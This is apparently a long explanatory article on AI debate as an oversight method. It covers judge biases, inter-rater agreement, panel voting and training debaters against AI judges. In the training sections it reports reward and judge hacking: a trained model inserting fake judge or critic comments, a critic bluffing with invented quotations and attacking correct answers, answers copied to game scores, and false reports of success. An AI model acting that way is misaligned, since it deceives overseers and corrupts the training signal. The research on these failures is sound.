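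However, this doesn't make 8.6 points an upper limit. The researchers selected the arguments for their effect on AI models, and a debater who trained against human verdicts might find more effective ones. The debaters also knew nothing about the individual judge.

### Who speaks first

In the same study, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second, so the first speaker won 63% and 59% of the debates, respectively.

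The speaking order never varied within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in the stories about a briefcase and a trophy. The apparent advantage of speaking first may instead have arisen because the culprits in the first two stories looked guiltier.

In the unaltered debates, the six AI models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair of stories and 8 of 12 on the second. If anything, the first pair was harder for them, whereas people did better on it. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and a story that is hard for an AI model may be easy for a person.

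Even if the effect is real, it may not hold elsewhere. In the earlier debates about moral dilemmas, the AI judge usually favoured the second speaker, so an organiser can't assume which position has the advantage and correct for it. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, then prepared each debate in both orders. This balances any advantage across many verdicts, but each judge still reads only one order, so comparing the two orders of a single debate takes at least two judges.

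### When checking an answer makes people trust it more

Judges can also mislead themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

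Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

Participants were right 74% of the time without the extra questions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without checking would have done just as well.

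After researching online, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation.

That reasoning is partly right. Suppose someone gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers without ever making a right one look wrong. If the search turns up nothing, they should raise their confidence to 81%. But their average confidence across all wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because it drops to zero for each one the search exposes. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants must have been reading too much into searches that found nothing.

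The six questions may have failed because many were unhelpful. Where GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the early test by Bowman and colleagues to see why people had done so well with an unreliable AI assistant. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the assistant, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. This suggests that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant said. The evidence isn't conclusive, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations. But if participants did use this strategy, it would stop providing oversight once the assistant knew more than they did about everything.

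None of this tested a debate with several rounds. In a smaller experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The 73% is too close to GPT-3.5's 75% to show a difference.

The results matter most when the judge sees a single answer with a critique, because the judge knows the AI system gave that answer and may start out trusting it. When debaters are assigned sides, the organiser can avoid this by not telling the judge which answer the system would have chosen. That doesn't work if the judge can guess the system's choice, for example when the question is whether the system itself is safe.

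### Why the mistakes that remain are hard to see

An AI system can make errors that the judge is likely to miss even if the system doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this in research by AI agents.

The most important source of these errors is training on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. At first they catch 74 of the 100. If training eliminates every kind of mistake they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would catch only 9 of those 26, or 35%. After another round of training, 17 mistakes would remain and they would catch about 14%. The system now makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers are much more likely to miss the ones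 it makes.

AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In one example, an agent sets up a test of whether a model is scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test to the model. A reviewer looking for the usual human errors might not think to check file names.

The third reason is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten reports that seem to confirm one another may all share one error. The fourth is that AI agents can produce so much research that reviewers can't see how the pieces depend on one another. The fifth is that some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

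This is mainly a prediction about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples when given impossible coding tasks, but a reviewer could catch this by running the program. The best evidence for the first reason is still the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which reviewers accepted more wrong answers after the model's training.

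Debate doesn't always expose a debater's mistake. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, it may overlook the mistake too, and then the judge never hears about it.

### Whether the opponent can point out the manipulation

When Alice does use a manipulative style, Bob can point it out, for example by explaining that she has left out a third possibility or by restating her jargon in plain words to show how little it means. A judge who hears only one adviser doesn't have this help.

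The detective study gives some evidence that this would work. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. If noticing the manipulation caused the whole difference, the manipulated side would lose its advantage once everyone noticed.

But only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate identified the correct side, and 11% identified the style. The order of the questions also allows another explanation, because someone who has just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased.

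Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were in the unaltered debate, so nobody pointed out a fallacy. The study shows that these styles can influence people when the opponent argues about the case and ignores the style. It provides little evidence about debates in which the opponent responds to the manipulation, which would be easy to test with the same stories.

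To reduce errors, an objection also has to change what the judge does. In one pairing of models tested by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's objection led the judge to check different things, and the judge's error rate was 7.4 percentage points lower than with consultancy. Another judge treated the objection as one more opinion. Its error rate fell by only 1.2 points, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same.

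The opponent must also be about as skilled as the manipulator. In a study of 20 AI judges in legal cases, stronger AI advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests (Legal Futures, *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*). Using copies of one model for both sides removes most of this imbalance, although one side may still be easier to defend.

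A dishonest Bob can also accuse an honest Alice of manipulation. The judge then needs to check the passage Bob complains about, and shouldn't count the accusation itself against her.

### Checklists and rubrics for judges

Courts and debating competitions have dealt with fallible judges for much longer. Liu and colleagues cite research on courtroom judges who rely too much on quick intuition. That research recommends checklists and a fixed set of factors to consider before deciding. Competitive debating uses rubrics that tell judges what to score and how much each part counts.

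Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges of AI debates to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They say that similar methods have reduced the variation between courtroom judges. But a checklist could make judges agree more without removing a bias they all share. It might even strengthen the bias by directing them all to the same misleading feature.

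The study gives a reason for caution about rubrics. Before showing the debates to people, the researchers had an AI judge score both sides on a rubric adapted from school debating. It gave up to five points each for clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. They kept a debate only if both sides scored at least 27 out of 30. Speeches with deliberate fallacies passed, though sometimes only after revision. Logic was part of just one heading, so a speech could lose points for it and still count as excellent. A rubric meant to find the right answer should give much less credit for clarity and organisation, because a dishonest debater can supply them as easily as an honest one.

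Some judges may already use a better method. Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But they may have been more careful in general, or have read stories with clearer physical evidence. A new experiment could easily test the method by asking half the judges to list the physical evidence first.

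Nobody appears to have tested checklists or rubrics on people judging debates between AI systems. In the nearest test, by Recchia and colleagues, tailored questions did not help people check a single AI answer. Participants may have worked through the questions mechanically instead of thinking about the answer, and judges could do the same with a checklist.

Some other remedies have been tested in AI debates, including the verified quotations and short critiques described earlier. Kenton and colleagues also found that adding a rebuttal helped an AI judge they had deliberately weakened, bringing its accuracy close to that of the normal judge, which was given only an answer and a critique.

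### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

An organiser could also assume that judges have undiscovered biases and design the debate to allow for them. In the scheme from *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The organiser assumes that judges are wrong about at most a small share of questions, perhaps 1%. Bob may choose which questions make up that share at the start, and he can replace the judge's answer with his own whenever the debate reaches one of them.

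If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on any small group of judgments that might be mistaken. The organiser holds Bob to his selection with a kind of cross-examination, asking a copy of him from the start of the debate whether it would overrule a given answer. The organiser also asks the copy about a random sample of questions to check that it would overrule no more than 1% of the answers.

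The weakness is that 1% of all questions may include every question about a narrow subject. A commenter on the post pointed out that Bob could then overrule every judgment relevant to Alice's claim, and she would lose even if she was right. Measuring the 1% against the questions that come up in trained debates would avoid this, but judges would then have to be reliable on exactly the questions that debaters have steered them towards.

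Another commenter asked how anyone could choose the percentage without knowing the right answers. The reply was that a team of experts could spend much longer on a sample of the questions, and the organiser could compare their answers with the judges'. Failing that, the organiser could raise the percentage until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. The scheme is still a proposal, with no published experiments.

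### Testing for shared errors

The list of known biases is probably far from complete. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain that researchers have hardly examined the cognition behind the judgments that AI training depends on.

An organiser can look for shared errors without knowing their cause. Suppose 100 false arguments each go to one judge, and the judges accept 20. The organiser then shows each of those 20 to a new judge. If the errors were random, the new judges should accept about four. If they accept 15 or more, most of the errors are shared, and the organiser can read those arguments to see what they have in common.

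The arguments should come from debaters who are trying to win, because ordinary mistakes may not reveal the judges' weaknesses that matter. The organiser should also keep the results out of the debaters' training, or the debaters will learn which false arguments work.

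## Agreement between judges and decisions by panels

An organiser can count the mistakes that judges share when the correct answers are known, but otherwise can see only whether the judges agree. A simple percentage can make that agreement look much stronger than it is, and even real agreement doesn't guarantee that having several judges vote will produce better verdicts.

### Allowing for agreement by chance

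Suppose two judges read the same 100 arguments, and each calls 80 of them sound. They both call the same 70 sound and the same 10 unsound, so they agree on 80%. Even if each judge had picked 80 arguments at random without reading any, both would have said "sound" about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "unsound" about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on about 68% by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges improve on chance:

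κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The value is low in this case because both judges rejected only 10 of the 30 arguments that at least one of them rejected.

The same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6 if each judge had called half the arguments sound. If each had called 95 of 100 arguments sound and they had agreed on 90, kappa would be −0.05, because they would not have rejected any of the same arguments. An organiser looking for rare flaws could easily mistake that 90% agreement for success. It helps to report the percentage agreement, kappa and the number of arguments each judge rejected.

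For marks on a scale, weighted kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and people interpret its values much like those of kappa.

### What a low value can mean

The judges may be careless. An organiser can check this by giving a judge the same argument twice, some days apart, without mentioning the repeat. Judges who often contradict themselves are guessing or not paying attention.

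Judges may also disagree because the question is unclear. If the organiser asks whether an argument is sound, one judge may check whether each step follows and another may check whether the conclusion is true. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* when they sorted studies by which aspects of argument quality each one covered. They disagreed about where to put fallacies, since an error in reasoning can affect every aspect, and had to refine their instructions.

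Judges may also disagree because they have different standards. One may accept a claim about a drug based on a single good trial, while another wants three. Clearer instructions won't remove that disagreement unless the organiser decides which standard to apply.

Removing judges who disagree with the others raises kappa, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Romberg and colleagues criticise this practice because it treats every difference of view as an error. The practice is easier to defend when the question has a factual answer, but even then the judge who disagrees may be right.

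### How well people agree about arguments

Sternlicht and colleagues used a collection of 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people from 1 to 5 for how good an opening speech it was. The researchers used weighted kappa to measure agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches. They show the human average only on a chart whose scale runs to about 0.4, so agreement was modest. Some AI judges matched or exceeded the human average.

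AI judges also got a higher kappa if they used the scale as people do. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although its ranking of the speeches was further from the average human ranking. An organiser who cares which speeches are better should therefore compare rankings too.

Romberg and colleagues compared three groups who had marked the same 304 arguments from online debates. Agreement on overall quality, measured by alpha, was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among students new to the task and 0.14 among online workers. The experts had developed the list of qualities to mark. With all three groups combined, alpha fell to 0.12.

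Agreement among experts and students together was only 0.13, lower than within either group alone, which suggests that the groups had different standards. A system that perfectly predicted the students' average marks would still have missed the experts' by an average of 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3.

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) collected the online workers' marks, ten for each argument, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*. Individual workers barely agreed with one another, but their average mark for overall quality agreed with the experts' average at an alpha of 0.43. Much of the disagreement must have been noise that averaging removed.

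The workers' averages agreed least with the experts' on whether an argument dealt with foreseeable objections (−0.17). Agreement was also low on whether it would persuade its audience (0.13) and whether its premises gave enough support to its conclusion (0.18). The last figure is worrying because judges of an argument tree must decide something very similar at every step. But it rose to 0.31 when the researchers used a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers, so the low value partly reflects how they combined the marks.

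The experts' alphas were lowest for emotional appeal and dealing with objections, at 0.26 and 0.27 even for the two experts who agreed best. Yet all three gave identical marks for dealing with objections on 45% of the arguments, more than for any other aspect. Most arguments ignored objections and got the lowest mark, so the experts would often have agreed by chance.

Asking judges a simpler question doesn't necessarily improve agreement. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes an earlier project that asked online workers only whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech. The average kappa was 0.12. By contrast, *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports alphas of 0.77 to 0.95 for two people marking the quality of school essays. People can agree closely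 about argumentative writing in some settings, but an organiser can't assume they will.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose five judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The panel is right 68% of the time if *p* is 60%, but only 32% of the time if *p* is 40%, because voting makes the more common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

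An average accuracy above 50% is not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on the easier 40% of questions, but only 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 60%, but a large panel makes more mistakes than a single judge.

| Judges on the panel | Each right 60% of the time on every question | Each right 40% of the time on every question | Each right 90% of the time on 40% of questions and 40% on the rest |
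|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 59% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 49% |

The judges in the last column share a weakness. Extra votes therefore reinforce their mistakes instead of correcting them, as with the shared biases described earlier.

Carro and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in two small AI judges. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first in each round, and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. A panel of copies that all read the true side second would probably do worse than a single copy. The organiser could reduce the problem by showing each order to half the panel, but adding copies that read the same order wouldn't help.

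### Votes and discussions among people

Carro and colleagues also tested panels in their study of ten unfamiliar technologies. They formed the voting panels after the experiment by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate and given their verdicts separately.

With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence from 0 to 100, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Under this weighting, one judge at 95 outvotes two at 40 and 45. Both rises in accuracy were statistically significant.

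Voting explains only part of these gains of almost 20 points. The pooled accuracy of individual judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. If they had voted in independent groups of three, the formula predicts a rise from about 48% to 63%. Voting makes the improvement look larger because it lowers accuracies below 50% and raises those above 50%. Comparing a panel's accuracy after a debate (62.5%) with one person's (58.6%) is more useful.

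The advantage of weighting is even less certain. The weighted vote was right for 47 of the 72 groups and the simple vote for 45. With so few groups, the 95% interval for the weighted vote's accuracy runs from about 54% to 75%. The panels did much worse when most members had started with a false general belief about the technology. The weighted vote was right for 16 of those 36 groups, compared with 31 of the other 36.

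In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in groups of two to four. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The experiment is too small to rule out that discussion improves accuracy by about five points, but the added confidence isn't evidence of better verdicts.

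Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% before the discussion to 57.1% after it, or three more people answering correctly, which could easily be chance.

### Panels of AI judges

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues again assigned each judge a true or a false general belief. Judges with the true belief outnumbered those with the false belief by one in half the panels, and the reverse was true in the other half. Some panels consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, with each judge assigned a different demographic background.

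| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| 3 copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
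| 3 mixed judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for discussion without forced consensus give the accuracy of individual judges, and the other rows give the accuracy of the panel's decision. Most of the results for copies are close to 50% because the experiment assigned beliefs to the judges. After the debate, a majority vote of three copies was right 95% of the time when the majority held the true belief and 12% of the time when it held the false one. The averages therefore don't show how accurate a panel would be without assigned beliefs.

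Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three after the debate or discussion under any of the rules. Adding four judges did little to improve accuracy when the new judges held the same two beliefs in almost the same proportions.

Forcing the judges to agree significantly reduced accuracy. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 54% of the time when the panel had to reach a consensus, compared with 25% when it didn't. However, about 16 of 386 panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Correct decisions fell by only 19 in total, so this scoring rule could explain much of the drop.

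Discussion clearly helped only the mixed panels of seven, where accuracy rose by six points. Accuracy had fallen by three points during the debate, so these judges ended only three points above where they had started. The smaller mixed panels also improved, but not significantly after correction for the number of tests.

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed panels, such judges gave up a wrong answer more often, clearly so with seven judges. This could be because different models notice different mistakes or because the judges had different demographic backgrounds, since Carro and colleagues changed both at once. They didn't test voting in mixed panels.

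The AI results come from hundreds of panels, many more than the human results do, but all the panels judged debates about the same 100 pairs of statements on ten technologies. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary.

Sternlicht and colleagues also combined the marks of 15 strong AI judges, but the result matched the average human ranking no better than the best single model did. Combining three weak models gave a small improvement. The test measured agreement with people's opinions of speeches, so it doesn't show whether pooling models would produce more correct verdicts.

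### Choosing a panel

An organiser who has a set of questions with known answers can choose a panel as follows.

1. **Measure single judges first.** Have at least nine judges read debates on each test question and give their verdicts separately. Calculate accuracy for each kind of question, such as notice periods and liability in supply contracts. If judges are usually wrong about one kind, a larger panel will make things worse, so those questions need better judges or better evidence.

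2. **Choose the size from the test results.** Draw panels of three, five and seven at random from the nine verdicts on each question, and see how often the majority is right. This includes the effect of shared errors, which the formula leaves out. Stop at the size where accuracy levels off. One judge who is right 70% of the time does better than five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, so training or selecting judges may be a better use of the money. Marks for quality may need more people than verdicts do. When Wachsmuth and colleagues split their ten marks per argument into two sets of five, agreement with the experts on overall quality was 0.43 for one set and 0.28 for the other, and they suggest that ten might be enough.

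3. **Keep the judges independent.** Record each judge's verdict and confidence before the judges have any contact. Give half of them the debate in the opposite order. For an important question, run several debates and give each to different judges, because judges who read the same transcript can all fall for the same false argument. With AI judges, use different models and check that they make different mistakes. If two judges are each wrong on 40% of test questions, they should both be wrong on about 16% if their errors are independent. If they are both wrong on 35%, the second adds very little.

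4. **Start with a simple majority and an odd number of judges.** Weight votes by confidence only if the confident verdicts in the test were right more often. This was true of the people in Carro and colleagues' study, but AI judges with a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. AISI also suggests giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and lists the value of such weighting for alignment as an open question. If errors are independent and the organiser knows each judge's accuracy *p*, the best weight is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A judge who is right 90% of the time then gets about five times the vote of one who is right 60% of the time.

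5. **Require more votes if accepting a wrong answer would be costly.** Suppose each of five independent judges accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A simple majority accepts 94% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. Requiring four votes lowers these figures to 74% and 0.7%.

6. **Don't force a split panel to agree.** The judges can discuss the question after voting, and their reasons may reveal an unclear term or a missing document. The organiser can then run a new debate on that point and give it to judges who haven't seen the first one.

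## Using the scores to train AI systems

A wrong verdict used only once does limited harm, but if developers reward an AI system whenever a judge accepts its argument, one weakness in the judge can affect everything the system writes afterwards. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this kind of training, so the main question is whether the judge stays reliable while the debaters learn.

### What changes when a score becomes a reward

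Reinforcement learning makes a model produce more of the kinds of answers that score better than others. These can include answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses, even if nobody instructed the model to do so.

Suppose a judge accepts ordinary answers 70% of the time, but one answer in 100 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept it 95% of the time, right or wrong. If each round of training multiplies each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, the phrase appears in about half of all answers after 15 rounds and in 99% after 30. The judge's approval rate rises from 70% to 95%, which looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know the right answers. This is judge hacking, a form of what researchers call reward hacking.

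In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from documents, using word-matching measures that take little compute to approximate the qualities AI judges score. On a set of biomedical questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 51% before training to 21% after, counting only answers they stated themselves. They had learned to copy passages from the documents, which a judge that checks whether an answer is faithful to its source would rate highly. A type of penalty that developers often use to prevent such behavior made the copying worse.

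The average score from one widely used AI judge was also misleading. The judge returned no score for 28–41% of answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% before training. Anyone who trains on a judge's scores should count the missing ones.

### An AI model in the judge's place

A small training run might use 500 debates at each of 100 steps. If a person took ten minutes to judge each debate, the 50,000 verdicts would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Kenton and colleagues add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They expect developers to use the current generation of AI models as judges when training the next. People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

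An AI judge adds a second source of error. People may be systematically wrong, and the AI judge may systematically differ from what people would decide. If each happens on 5% of questions, the AI judge could be wrong on as many as 10%. Developers can estimate how often the AI judge differs from people by having people judge a sample of the same debates. Some of the sample should come from late in training, when the debaters have learned to tailor their arguments to the AI judge.

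As the study by Carro and colleagues showed, we can learn little about one AI judge by checking another. Buhl and colleagues also consider a judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. They would want evidence that the judge can't do this, but don't know whether such evidence will be available for very capable judges.

### The first trained debaters

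In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained AI debaters at Anthropic to argue about stories that the judge couldn't see. The reward for each argument depended on how strongly the judge preferred the answer it supported to the other one. The debaters never saw each other's arguments. The judge, also an AI, trained alongside them on questions with known answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the verdicts weren't clearly more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge, which isn't possible where nobody knows the answers.

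In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a judge to predict human verdicts, using the debates and consultancies that Michael, Khan and their colleagues had collected. They then kept the judge fixed while training the debaters, which wrote two versions of each speech and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in their side. Training the debaters this way raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants the same way did not improve it.

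The researchers also tested the arguments on a second judge that had not been used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants had learned probably worked only on the judge they had trained against. A developer can run this check without knowing the right answers.

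The benefit of debate may have come mostly from showing the judge both sides. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when they read two separate consultancies, in which the sides argued for opposite answers without replying to each other.

### Training with a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic keeps the reward accurate over a long training run. Alice, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems. Bob, the same model with different instructions, wrote one critique of each solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Alice was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better.

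The judge read each exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers trained a single model on both roles. For comparison, they also trained Alice with no critic, and with rewards based on the true answers instead of the judge's votes.

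| What the reward was based on | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The true answers show how much better training could have gone with a perfect judge. The share of that gap which debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 45% is a rough figure because it depends on a single training run with the true answers. That run's peak could plausibly have been as low as 75.9%, in which case the same two points would be 66% of the gap.

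The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when the peak comes and so can't stop training there. With no critic, the judge approved more and more of Alice's answers while fewer of them were right. With a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. That correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

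Some other remedies didn't work. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy. When the researchers trained Alice on a fifth of the problems, she learned to please the judge faster, and that skill carried over to new problems better than her mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore do a lot of damage.

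### What the critic learned

Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer, so he learned to attack correct solutions anyway. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped. In others, he complained about the wording of the problem, used capital letters, or claimed there was a catastrophic flaw and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

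The judge favoured long critiques, and Alice's accuracy had collapsed when their length was unlimited, so the researchers penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Nobody knows how far the limit could be relaxed for harder subjects, where explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words.

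Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted these bluffs. A rebuttal from Alice largely made up for the weaker judge but made no difference with the normal judge.

Another experiment suggests why Bob didn't become more helpful. The researchers gave him the true answers during training and rewarded him for saying whether Alice was right, which he learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. So a critic can know that an answer is wrong and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge. In this case, the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

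### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both debaters and a much smaller Llama model as the judge. Alice's answers became more accurate, and debate worked better than training with no critic, though not as well as training on the true answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with Alice at first and attack her solution in its last turn, when she could no longer reply.

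The answers could improve even though the verdicts got worse. Suppose 70% of Alice's answers are right. At first, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so 78% of its verdicts are correct. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so 42.5% of its verdicts are correct. But a right answer is now four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so Alice still has a reason to get the answer right.

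Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for bad reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. On that view, a harsh critic is less dangerous than no critic. But verdicts reached with a harsh critic would be useless to someone who wanted to know whether a particular answer was right. And if the judge eventually rejected everything, the model would have nothing to learn from.

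Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the problems used. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and the judging was nearly as easy, so the team limited how much the model could reason before answering. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which left both debaters with more mathematics to learn. They also updated all the model's parameters.

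Length probably mattered too. The other team allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the length of Kenton and colleagues' longest critique. Kenton and colleagues' own runs without a length limit had also gone badly. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in their main experiment. The other team's published results come from a single run of each version, and nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

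### Longer debates and stronger critics

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated them by selecting from a large pool of arguments. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 requests and about $500 per question. A weaker model scored every exchange. The researchers then calculated which solution would win if Alice picked the best of several solutions and Bob picked the best of several critiques.

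The main results cover 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs. With no critic, choosing the programs that the judge liked best made Alice win more often but be right less often. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further for programming and puzzles but lowered it for proofs. Longer thinking without debate didn't account for the gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate for proofs.

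Choosing Bob's best critique was hardly better than using an ordinary one. This is surprising, because debate training relies on Alice and Bob improving together. It also seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which using a critic that wasn't trained gave results no better than having no critic.

The results may differ because selection considers each question separately, so Alice can't discover a trick that beats the same critic on thousands of questions, as she can in training. The estimates were also too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, which would be inexpensive to try in training.

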